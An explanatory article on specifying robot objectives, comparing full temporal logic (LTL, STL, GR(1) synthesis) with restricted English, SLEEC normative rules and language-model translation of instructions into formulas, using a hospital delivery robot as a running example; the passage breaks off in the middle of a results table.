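# Specifying robot objectives in natural language and soft constraints instead of full temporal logic

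## What does full temporal logic ask of the person who writes a robot's task?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system should behave over time, such as what must always hold, what must eventually happen, or what must hold until something else does. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977 for specifying programs, and roboticists later adopted it for specifying robots' tasks. A person writes the task as a formula. A planner, a program with a model of the robot and its surroundings, then computes behaviour that provably satisfies the formula. The proof makes the method attractive, but few people can write the formula, so researchers have developed several looser ways of stating a task.

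A nurse might tell a hospital robot, "Take the medicine to room 4 within five minutes, keep out of the theatre corridor, and try not to pass close to people." A human porter would understand this order at once, but a planner cannot use it as it stands.

### From a floor plan to a trace

The planner needs basic statements, called atomic propositions, that are true or false at each moment. Two are enough for most of the order: d, "the robot is in room 4 with the medicine", and c, "the robot is in the theatre corridor".

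Someone also has to decide which propositions hold in each state the robot can reach. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a labelling function, which takes a state and returns the set of true propositions. The labels often come from a map. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) divides the robot's workspace into convex polygons and gives each polygon a proposition that is true exactly when the robot is inside it. Other propositions record which of the robot's devices are on and what its yes-or-no sensors detect.

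Let the robot drive, read off the labels once a second, and the result is a trace: the moment-by-moment record of which propositions hold. A very short trip that cuts through the corridor might leave this one, where { } marks a moment at which neither proposition holds:

{ }, { }, {c}, { }, {d}, {d}, {d}, and so on for ever

Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) describe such traces. They combine propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), plus a few temporal operators.

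| Formula | Holds at a given moment if |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next moment |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment before that |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later moment ("eventually") |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later moment ("always") |

Only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, "at no time does φ fail".

Without the deadline, the order's first two clauses translate to F d ∧ G ¬c. The trace above satisfies F d but violates G ¬c at its third moment. Moving one bracket gives F(d ∧ G ¬c), which requires the robot to reach room 4 and stay out of the corridor from then on. The same trace satisfies this formula.

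Two formulas are equivalent when exactly the same traces satisfy both. Appearance is a poor guide to equivalence: G ¬c is equivalent to ¬F c, but F d ∧ G ¬c is not equivalent to F(d ∧ G ¬c). Schön and colleagues judge translations by equivalence. A dataset records a reference formula for each sentence, and a translator's output counts as correct if it is equivalent to that formula. Errors in the reference formulas therefore make the score less reliable.

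### Adding seconds and metres

LTL can express the order of events, but its operators describe positions along a trace and carry no durations in seconds, as Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*. If each step lasts exactly one second, an author could express "within five minutes" by nesting the X (next) operator three hundred deep. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced a more practical tool, signal temporal logic (STL), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. STL attaches a time interval to each temporal operator, and its basic statements are conditions on measured quantities such as distance or speed.

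With time running in one-second steps, the firm part of the nurse's order goes together like this:

1. d holds at second t if the robot is in room 4 with the medicine at that second.
2. F[0,300] d holds if d is true at second 0, or at second 1, and so on up to second 300. One success among the 301 readings is enough.
3. G[0,300] ¬c holds if the robot is outside the corridor at second 0, and at second 1, and at every other reading up to second 300. One failure ruins it.
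4. F[0,300] d ∧ G[0,300] ¬c requires both.

This formula is a hard constraint, a rule that every acceptable plan must satisfy. It also contains many decisions that the nurse never made. A robot that delivers at second 200 violates it by driving through the corridor at second 250 on its way to another job, but would satisfy it by waiting until second 301. A robot also satisfies it by carrying the medicine into room 4 and straight back out, because d has to hold for only one reading. A robot moving at a metre per second can clip the corner of the corridor between two readings without leaving any c in the trace.

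The nurse may have cared about the corridor only during the delivery. In that case (¬c) U[0,300] d is closer to the intended meaning, but "until" is easy to get wrong because its definition varies. In LTL the left side of "until" may fail at the moment the right side comes true, which is why Quartey writes "avoid b until the goal g" as (¬b) U (g ∧ ¬b). *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of STL in which the left side must still hold at that moment. The difference doesn't matter for c and d, since the robot cannot be in both places at once, but it does matter for regions that overlap.

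The formula does not yet include "Try not to pass close to people". "Close" gives no distance, and "try" allows exceptions, which makes the clause a soft constraint. A plan may break a soft constraint by incurring a penalty or when a more important rule requires it. The writer could replace the clause with a hard constraint, "never within one metre of anyone", or G[0,300] (distance to nearest person > 1), but then one visitor standing in the only doorway would rule out every plan.

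### How well a run satisfies the formula

Because STL deals in measured quantities, a run of the robot can do better than merely pass. Robustness is a number that is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and whose size gives the margin. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, credit the idea for continuous signals to Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. The rules, in the one-step-at-a-time form that Fushimi and colleagues use, need nothing beyond minimum, maximum and a change of sign:

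- A basic condition h(x) > 0 scores h(x) itself.
- ¬φ scores minus the score of φ.
- φ ∧ ψ scores the smaller of the two scores, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- F over an interval takes the best score in the interval, and G takes the worst.
- For φ U ψ, take each moment in the interval, find the smaller of ψ's score there and φ's worst score up to there, and keep the best result.

For the hospital robot, let the score of d be the number of metres the robot is inside room 4, and the score of c the number of metres it is inside the corridor, both negative when it is outside. This example assumes that the medicine never leaves the robot. A run that gets 1.5 metres into the room in time and comes no closer to the corridor than 0.4 metres scores min(1.5, 0.4) = 0.4. If the robot cuts 0.2 metres into the corridor on the way, the score is min(1.5, −0.2) = −0.2. If it comes no closer to the corridor than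 0.4 metres but is never within 3 metres of room 4 by second 300, the score is min(−3, 0.4) = −3.

Donzé and colleagues state two theorems about this number. The first is that a run with a positive score satisfies the formula and a run with a negative score violates it, while a score of zero is inconclusive. The second is useful for a robot that never follows its planned path exactly. If a run scores 0.4, any other run whose measured quantities stay within less than 0.4 of it at every moment also satisfies the formula.

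The minimum is a crude measure, though, because it reflects only the worst moment of a run. A run that comes within 0.4 metres of the corridor for one second gets the same score as one that stays 0.4 metres from it throughout. The late robot's score is also in metres short of the door, when the nurse would want to know how many seconds late it was. Donzé and Maler had earlier defined a companion measure for robustness in time.

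### What the planner guarantees

Given a formula, a model of the robot and a set of starting states, standard methods can compute a controller under which every run from those states satisfies the formula, provided that such a controller exists. Testing cannot guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only the formula, and it depends on the model and the labels. Quartey calls the plan correct "relative to its specification, grounding, and action model", where grounding means tying the words of the instruction to things the robot can detect. If the map shows the theatre corridor a metre narrower than it is, the robot can drive inside the real corridor even though the proof of G[0,300] ¬c remains valid.

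Kress-Gazit and colleagues explicitly assume perfect sensors and a fully known workspace, and they guarantee that the robot will carry out its task only in environments that satisfy a separate formula. In their running example, a robot looks for a character named Nemo, and the environment formula allows Nemo to come into view only in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If the robot senses Nemo in region 9, the controller has no next move. If somebody picks the robot up and moves it to another room, execution will most likely halt.

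### What the writer pays

Most obviously, full temporal logic requires exactness. To write an STL formula, a person must choose the atomic propositions, the operators, the time intervals and the scope of each condition, as Fushimi and colleagues observe, "even for seemingly simple task descriptions". The Nemo task takes three short sentences in English: look in four regions; if you find Nemo, turn the camera on and stay put; if he disappears, turn it off and resume the search. The formula needs one sensor proposition, thirteen robot propositions and a clause, absent from the English, stating that the sensor's reading cannot change while the robot is outside those four regions. Software can generate the clauses about which rooms are adjacent, but not the assumptions about Nemo.

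Small slips also survive easily, because a wrong formula is usually still a well-formed one. Quartey's example is F(k ∧ F f), which looks like "go to the kitchen, then the fridge". It does require a fridge visit at or after a kitchen visit. It does not forbid the robot to visit the fridge first as well. Schön and colleagues, drawing on a 2016 survey, count the difficulty of writing formulas as one of the two main bottlenecks in applying formal methods, the other being scalability. (People misread finished formulas too, so a second pair of eyes helps less than one would hope.)

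Experts also make mistakes when they write these rules. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote ten rules for a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. One rule originally required the robot to start herding a cat unless it was already herding a mouse, but made no exception for a dog appearing at the same moment. Because other rules required the robot to herd the dog and forbade it to herd both, the synthesis program produced no controller.

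When no behaviour satisfies the formula, the planner returns no plan, even for the parts of the task that were possible. Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, distinguish unsatisfiable specifications from unrealizable ones. An unsatisfiable specification fails whatever happens around the robot, as the nurse's order does if room 4 opens only onto the theatre corridor. An unrealizable specification fails because the surroundings can defeat the robot in at least one permitted way, for instance if staff may shut the only other door. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, gives a starker example of unrealizability, a rule that contains no contradiction but that only a system that could see the future could obey.

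When no controller can satisfy a specification, the cause can be hard to find. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a thirteen-line specification for a robot that plays hide-and-seek. Every line looks sensible, but nothing prevents the "found the target" sensor from firing while the robot is still counting. If it does, one rule makes the robot start hiding, another keeps it counting, and a third forbids it to do both. Synthesis tools of the time reported the failure without the reason, so Raman and Kress-Gazit set out to build a way to diagnose it. They also warn of an opposite failure, in which the written assumptions about the environment are impossible to meet. The robot then has to do the task only if something impossible happens, so a controller that does nothing can be correct.

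Deadlines and distances add more ways for a task to be impossible. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (2026) lists the robot's dynamics, actuator limits and conflicting time constraints as causes. In the hospital order, if room 4 is 150 metres away and the robot's top speed is 0.4 metres per second, the trip takes 375 seconds and no plan meets the deadline. A failure during a run is worse. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) describes a vehicle in a narrow or partly blocked lane where no manoeuvre meets all of its requirements. The controller falls back on stopping or waiting, and the vehicle itself becomes an obstruction.

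Full temporal logic can also require a lot of computation. If nothing in the building changes, the planner needs to find only one path that satisfies the formula. If doors close and people walk about, it needs a strategy that works whatever they do, as if the environment were an opponent in a game. This problem is called reactive synthesis. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, gave the classical treatment for LTL, for which the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Pnueli attributes the two exponentials to two steps. Translating the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress through the task, can make it exponentially larger than the formula. That automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, and making it deterministic, so that it has exactly one, can enlarge it exponentially again.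 By comparison, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 when n is 3 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) notes that checking a finished design against an LTL formula is only singly exponential. By Pnueli's account, the doubly exponential result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

The way round it was to restrict the formulas. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, study a class known as GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1:

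(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

GF p means "p holds again and again, forever". The m p's are assumptions about the environment and the n q's are goals for the system, and none of them contains temporal operators. In the hospital example, if the ward door keeps opening, the robot must keep visiting room 4. Bloem and colleagues solve such games in a number of steps proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of states and a step is an operation on a whole set of states at once. N can grow exponentially with the number of propositions, so *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) gives the total running time as singly exponential, or polynomial if the number of propositions is fixed.

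Part of this saving comes from giving the writer more work. Bloem and colleagues acknowledge that their method avoids the two computationally demanding constructions because the user supplies the requirements as deterministic automata. The writer also has to sort every requirement into assumption or guarantee. Some requirements do not fit the fragment. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* gives the example "eventually the robot always stays in some stable zone", and a single requirement of this kind makes the ordinary GR(1) algorithm inapplicable. Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who built their robot controllers on this fragment, reported that most of the tasks they met could be written in it or recast to fit.

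Synthesis for full LTL has meanwhile become much more practical. *SemML 2.0* (2026) describes a line of tools that have won the LTL tracks of the field's annual competition since 2018. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested large reasoning models on the 1,586 specifications of the 2025 competition, with all comments and names removed. The models wrote candidate designs, a model checker tested each one and returned its errors, and the combination outperformed the dedicated tools. The worst-case bound still holds, but it is less and less what keeps people from using the method. The experiment started from specifications that somebody had already written, so it did not test how hard they are to write.

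### Semi-formal specifications

The nurse's sentence is a semi-formal specification. Such a specification states a robot's task in natural or restricted language, or with rules that can be broken, and its exact meaning depends on a further step such as translation, weighting or judgement. There are four main ways to turn such a statement into something a machine can check, and they remove different difficulties.

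With restricted English, the writer uses only the sentence patterns of a fixed grammar, and a parser always translates each pattern into a formula the same way. The writer doesn't need logical notation, and fixed rules settle questions of scope. If the grammar produces only GR(1) formulas, synthesis also takes little computation. The writer can still specify an impossible task, as happened in Raman and Kress-Gazit's hide-and-seek example, which was written in structured English.

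Alternatively, the writer describes the task in their own words and a language model translates the description into a formula. The writer then has no grammar to learn, and the model sets the scopes and thresholds. The planner's difficulties remain and may grow. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* names language models that generate impossible deadlines as a frequent source of infeasible specifications.

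If rules can be broken, the planner doesn't have to reject every plan that fails to satisfy all of them. Each rule has a penalty or a rank, and when rules conflict, the planner looks for the least bad plan. The writer usually still needs formulas, and must also supply the penalties or ranks.

The remaining route leaves the rule in natural language and uses a model to judge whether a plan or a run complies with it. The writer needs no formula or threshold, and nobody has to solve a synthesis problem for that rule, but there is also no proof of compliance. The model could be given "Try not to pass close to people" word for word, and it would decide whether 80 centimetres counts as close.

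## What can be said in restricted English with fixed rules?

Restricted English is the oldest of the four approaches. Its grammar is fixed, so anyone can look up how the machine will translate a sentence.

Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas defined a restricted English grammar for robot instructions in *Translating Structured English to Robot Controllers* (2008). The user states where the robot starts, what its sensors may detect, how it must react and which places it must visit. The program translates these statements into a GR(1) formula, in which every goal has the form GF q, so "visit room 4" means "be in room 4 infinitely often". A robot with only that goal can drive there and stay, but if it must also visit the pharmacy, it will keep travelling between the two indefinitely.

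### Patterns for missions and requirements

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues collected missions from the robotics literature for *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) and distilled them into 22 patterns, each with a name, a description in English and a formula. Here are three, for a kitchen k and a fridge f:

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sequenced visit | Visit k, and visit f then or later | F(k ∧ F f) |
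| Ordered visit | The same, with no visit to f before k | F(k ∧ F f) ∧ (¬f U k) |
| Patrolling | Keep visiting both | GF k ∧ GF f |

The first formula is the one in Quartey's example, which a robot can satisfy even if it goes to the fridge first. With the catalogue, the writer can pick the stricter formula without having to construct it. They still have to know that "sequenced" and "ordered" differ, and everyday English gives no hint which of the two rules out the early visit. (A catalogue like this can also serve as the target for a program that translates free sentences.)

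FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, adds time limits. The writer fills in slots for the circumstances, the component, the timing and the response, as in "when smoke the robot shall within 120 seconds satisfy support_called". Write m for the smoke alarm and e for the call, with one-second steps, and the meaning is:

(m → F[0,120] e) ∧ G((¬m ∧ X m) → X F[0,120] e)

The first half of the formula covers an alarm that is already sounding at the start, and the second half covers any alarm that starts later. "When" therefore refers to the moment the condition becomes true, so an alarm that rings for ten minutes requires one call. "Whenever" refers to every moment the condition holds. The formula then becomes G(m → F[0,120] e), and the robot has to keep calling about every two minutes until the ringing stops.

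### SLEEC rules

Some restricted languages leave the mission alone and limit how the robot carries it out. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Townsend and colleagues proposed SLEEC rules in 2022 as something that ethicists, lawyers and other specialists could write together with engineers. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a form that amounts to this:

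when *trigger* then *response* within *t*, unless *condition* then *alternative*

The trigger and the response are events, such as a smoke alarm or a call for help. The condition uses measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any moment, such as whether the user is dressed. A rule may have several "unless" clauses or none, and an "otherwise" clause can supply a fallback for a missed deadline.

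*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines exactly which runs obey such a rule. One of its examples, for a robot that helps people dress, is "when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed". The definitions specify several things that the English does not.

The robot checks the measure only once, when the user makes the request. If the user is dressed when asking at noon and undresses at 12:05, the robot must still open the curtains by 12:30. If the user is already undressed at noon, the rule does not apply to that request, so the robot may open the curtains or leave them closed. Oddly, a rule written without a time limit has a limit of zero, so the response must come at the same instant as the trigger.

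### What does "unless" mean?

Most people would probably read that rule as a ban on opening the curtains while the user is undressed. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) explains why it does not translate "unless" that way. It uses a longer curtain rule, which Townsend and colleagues wrote for a nursing home. The robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells the user why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

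Somebody first has to tidy up the words. "Tells" occurs twice, once for a request and once for an announcement, so Troquard and colleagues replace it with "asks" and "says". Each basic statement then gets a letter:

- a: the user asks the robot to open the curtains
- d: the user is dressed
- h: the user is highly distressed
- o: the robot must open the curtains
- n: the robot must not open the curtains
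- s: the robot must say why the curtains stay closed

The robot senses the first three, and the rule determines the others. (Distress comes in degrees, but here h is simply true or false.)

"Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests, but does not assert, that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome. A speaker can add without contradiction that Ana may attend remotely if she is in Rome. By a test that Troquard and colleagues take from the philosopher Paul Grice, anything a speaker can cancel in this way is only suggested and is not part of the sentence's meaning. Translating "φ unless ψ" as an exclusive or, under which exactly one of φ and ψ is true, would wrongly make the suggestion part of the meaning. That translation seems to work for "Ana is in Florence unless she is in Rome" only because nobody can be in both cities.

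The last clause of the curtain rule cancels its first exception by requiring the robot to open the curtains for an undressed user who is highly distressed. On the exclusive-or reading, the first exception would mean that the robot has no duty to open the curtains for an undressed user, so the rule would contradict itself.

Troquard and colleagues instead follow the logician W. V. O. Quine, who read "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, "if not ψ, then φ". This leaves open what happens when ψ is true. The words "in which case χ" fill the gap by adding ψ → χ:

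φ unless ψ in which case χ = (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

The curtain rule then compiles in four steps.

1. Bracket the rule so that each exception qualifies the one before it: if a, then (o unless ¬d, in which case (n ∧ s unless h, in which case o)).
2. The inner bracket becomes (¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (h → o).
3. The outer bracket becomes d → o, together with ¬d → the result of step 2.
4. Gather the conditions at the front of each part.

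The result is:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

This formula has no temporal operators. It determines which duties the robot has in a given situation, and a planner then computes how to carry them out.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) object to Quine's reading of "p unless q" as p ∨ q, although Inverardi also co-authored the translation above. Under this reading, a sentence with two exceptions could become either p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). These are not equivalent, because if only q is true, the first holds and the second fails. Assadi and Inverardi therefore drop "unless" and write the rule as an explicit if-then-else: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them.

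Does the robot behave any differently? Once the user has asked, there are only four cases to compare.

| User | Quine's reading | If-then-else |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed, not highly distressed | Open | Open |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | Open |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Keep closed and say why | Keep closed |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | Open |

The curtains open in the same cases. The only difference is the spoken explanation, which Assadi and Inverardi left out and could add to their second branch without changing anything else. Their worry is fair when "unless" appears alone, but in this rule every "unless" comes with an "in which case". The three conditions in the compiled formula exclude one another, so the formula already works as an if-then-else.

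Their general template needs more care than their example. It turns "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁", and so on. In the curtain example, c₀ stands for "the user is dressed", the negation of the first exception. Filling in the template with the rule's own conditions, in order, would instead give "if the user asks, open the curtains", and the robot would consider the exceptions only when the user hasn't asked.

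### Which exception wins?

The brackets in step 1 matter more than the choice between Quine and if-then-else. Troquard and colleagues note that one could also bracket the exceptions from the left, as Feng and colleagues do. With left bracketing, the last exception whose condition holds takes effect, whether or not the earlier ones apply. The curtain rule gives the same result with either bracketing, because a highly distressed user still gets open curtains.

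A rule for a rehabilitation robot does not. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, have the robot show the next exercise after a minute if the patient is not exercising. Three exceptions follow. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they want. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues nest the exceptions as Troquard and colleagues do. Here is what the two bracketings require of the robot when the patient has stopped exercising and has a physical problem:

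| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Nested exceptions | Last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert nurse |
| Yes | No | Encourage the patient | Suspend and alert nurse |
| Yes | Yes | Suspend and alert nurse | Suspend and alert nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the nesting deliberately. They want the robot to distinguish low motivation from a physical problem before it interrupts a session, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary mission logic. Under this nesting, however, a patient who completes every repetition and is in pain afterwards still gets another exercise. The English is identical under both bracketings, so a nurse who proofread the rule could not tell which behavior the robot would follow.

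### Checking a whole set of rules

Once every rule has a formula, a program can examine the whole set before any robot runs. Feng and colleagues' tool examines all the traces that obey every rule and looks for four kinds of fault.

- **Conflict:** in some situation, triggering a rule makes it impossible to go on obeying all the rules, whatever the robot does next.
- **Redundancy:** deleting a rule would allow no new behaviour. A 30-minute limit for opening the curtains is redundant if other rules already make the robot signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of the signal.
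- **Over-restriction:** no trace that obeys the rules contains some behaviour that the robot is meant to provide.
- **Insufficiency:** some trace that obeys the rules contains behaviour that the writers want to prevent. The short curtain rule has this fault, since it lets the robot open the curtains on an undressed user.

For over-restriction and insufficiency, the writers must first state the behaviour that they want or fear. The program cannot guess it.

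Calinescu and colleagues give an example from ALMI, a prototype robot that assists a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes if it finds the user on the floor, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at minute 1. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, and the fall rule forbids one until minute 4.

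The fall rule is also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot from calling for help when that person badly needs it. Calinescu and colleagues fix both faults by applying the ban only when the user is responsive and does not assent, and by shortening it to one minute. The robot then needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether anyone answers.

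The shorter ban removes the conflict when the user falls before the smoke alarm sounds. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the conflict can still occur when the alarm sounds first. Suppose it sounds at minute 0, giving the robot two minutes to call, and the robot has not yet called when the user falls at minute 1 and refuses help. The ban then lasts until minute 2, which is also the deadline for the call. A robot that calls immediately avoids this conflict. Calinescu and colleagues also resolve it by letting the smoke alarm override the ban while the robot is running, but the text of the rules does not include that priority.

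Faults like these seem to be common even in careful work. Feng and colleagues report on nine projects, ranging from care robots to a forest-protection system, for which teams including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist wrote 233 rules. Each team had already met to review its rules by hand and agree on them, but the tool still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 over-restrictions and 38 insufficiencies that the writers accepted as real. More than half of the faults were insufficiencies, where the rules failed to prevent something, and the most common repair was to add a rule. The writers were co-authors of the paper, though they had not built the tool, so they were probably more patient with it than staff on a busy ward would be.

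### Is it a good bargain?

The main attraction of a fixed translation is that people can inspect and correct it, though it may still contain errors at first. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) describes how re-encoding SLEEC rules for a different solver exposed a few soundness bugs in the existing logical encoding. An error in a fixed translation affects every rule that uses the faulty part, but one repair corrects them all.

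The checkers also miss some conflicts that users may expect them to catch. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, point out that the checkers treat the names of events as meaningless symbols. If one rule mutes notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning at the same moment, a reader can see the clash, but the checker reports nothing. The compiled curtain rule has a similar gap, because it allows o and n, the duties to open the curtains and not to open them, to both be true. Someone has to add that they cannot both be true, as De Sanctis and colleagues do when they state separately that their robot must never have to open and close the door at once. Feng, Marsso and colleagues use a language model to suggest such relations, which a program then filters and people review.

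Learning the grammar takes effort, but the software causes some of the difficulty. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, to write rules with an early version of their tool. The participants forgot to define events, chose the wrong data types and misspelled names. They often had to guess what was wrong because the tool did not check for these errors. The team has since added auto-completion and error checking.

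A better editor will not help if the writer and the program interpret a keyword differently. Someone who sees ¬ψ → φ for the first time knows to ask what it means, but has no reason to ask about "unless", "when" or a missing time limit, even though the examples above show that each of these can change what the robot does.

The firm part of the nurse's order from the hospital is easy to write in SLEEC: when the order arrives, deliver the medicine within five minutes, and when the order arrives, do not enter the theatre corridor within five minutes. (Entering is an event, so the second rule would not apply to a robot already standing in the corridor.) Other instructions do not fit the grammar at all. It has no word for "try", so it cannot directly express "Try not to pass close to people". The writer can ban close passes and list exceptions with "unless", but only the exceptions they think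 of in advance.

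## How is a free sentence turned into a formula, and how often is the formula right?

A language model accepts any sentence, including "Try not to pass close to people", and returns a formula. Unlike with restricted English, nobody can look up beforehand which formula a sentence will produce, and two wordings of the same order can produce different formulas. So researchers test translators on sentences that have reference formulas. In tests published in November 2026, the two strongest models got between 73 and 97 percent right, depending on the kind of sentence.

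### Taking the names out

Most translators split the work into steps. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical sequence for its system, Lang2LTL. For example, a user might tell a drone to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank.

1. Find the phrases that name things: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
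2. Match each phrase to an entry in the robot's map, here walmart and chase, and replace it with a letter. (The matching is a hard problem in its own right.)
3. Translate the remaining skeleton, "Go to A, but only after visiting B", into F A ∧ (¬A U B).
4. Put the names back: F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase).

Researchers call the version with letters "lifted". Lifting leaves the translator with far fewer symbols to handle. In Lang2LTL, step 3 involves ten operators and five letters, however many shops the city has. Researchers can also train the same translator on sentences about drones, circuits and office e-mail, because "A, but only after B" has the same structure whatever A and B stand for.

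Training still requires thousands of pairs of sentences and formulas, and few were available in 2023. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) used a program to generate random formulas, had GPT-3 (an OpenAI model) translate them into English, and had people correct the English. About 150 hours of work produced some 15,000 pairs, and they added 13,000 from two older datasets. They trained T5, a small Google model, on all of these pairs. It correctly translated 97.5 percent of the machine-written test sentences, but only 90.1 percent of the sentences from volunteers who were familiar with robot tasks.

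The 97.5 percent score came from writing operators as English words between their arguments, as in "prop_1 until prop_2". Putting the operator first, as in "until prop_1 prop_2", cut the score to 73 percent, although the two notations mean the same thing.

Lang2LTL was 81.8 percent accurate on commands about 21 cities that were not in its training data. It found names with 98.0 percent accuracy and matched them with 98.2 percent accuracy, so most of the errors probably arose in translating the skeleton. Liu and colleagues also tested the system on a four-legged robot, where it correctly translated 52 commands. Twelve of these were impossible to carry out, and the planner refused them. A rival method, in which a language model writes the robot's program directly, produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52 and did not recognise the impossible ones. The comparison may favour Lang2LTL, because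 the 52 appear to be the commands it translated correctly. It still shows that the intermediate formula is useful, because a planner can prove that a formula is impossible to satisfy.

### Keeping the formula grammatical

A language model writes a formula one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can make grammatical errors such as leaving a bracket open. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GraFT that prevents such errors. Before each token, a program works out which tokens the grammar of temporal logic allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. T5, the language model used in GraFT, then chooses among at most 20 tokens instead of its usual 32,182.

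Suppose the model has written "G (" and gives the next token a probability of 0.36 for A, 0.24 for ¬, 0.30 for a closing bracket and 0.10 for ∧. The last two cannot follow an opening bracket. Masking them and rescaling the rest gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for ¬. This never lowers the probability of the correct token. English and colleagues apply the same mask during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid tokens that the grammar already excludes.

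Translating "never enter A" as G(A) is a serious mistake, because G(A) means "always be in A". Yet G(A) is just as grammatical as the correct formula, G(¬A).

GraFT also replaces names with placeholders differently. When a chat model such as GPT-4o rewrites a sentence with placeholders, it may change other words too, and English and colleagues observed it dropping the word "eventually". GraFT instead uses BERT, a small model, to number each word: 0 for ordinary words, 1 for any word that refers to the first named thing, 2 for the second, and so on. BERT only labels the words, so none can go missing, and "it" can get the same number as "the asset" earlier in the sentence.

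English and colleagues tested GraFT on three older datasets of robot commands (CW, GLTL and Navi). The results depend heavily on the system's training data.

| Test dataset | Sentences | Distinct formulas | Accuracy, dataset included in training | Accuracy, trained on the other two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 2,130 | 39 | 99.9% | 63.2% |
| GLTL | 11,153 | 188 | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Navi | 7,079 | 142 | 99.1% | 21.2% |

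Each formula in these datasets has 50 or more sentences on average, so a translator trained on some of those sentences can do well by matching a new sentence to one of a few dozen known formulas. The last column better indicates how well the translator would work on someone else's robot.

Another way to get grammatical formulas is to have the model write in a language it already knows well. In *LTLCodeGen* by Rabiei, A.R. and colleagues (2025), the model writes a short Python program that builds the formula out of ready-made functions. For the nurse's order, without the deadline, the program would contain something like this:

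ltl_and(ltl_eventually(ap("room_4")), ltl_always(ltl_not(ap("theatre_corridor"))))

The program outputs F room_4 ∧ G ¬theatre_corridor. If the program contains a mistake, Python reports an error, and the model gets the error message and tries again.

Rabiei and colleagues gave a wheeled robot 45 tasks in a mock indoor environment and checked its path to see whether it did what the user wanted. The table shows how many tasks succeeded with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini.

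| Kind of task | Tasks | GPT-4o writes code | Same, without first explaining the task | GPT-4o writes the formula directly | GPT-4o-mini writes code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
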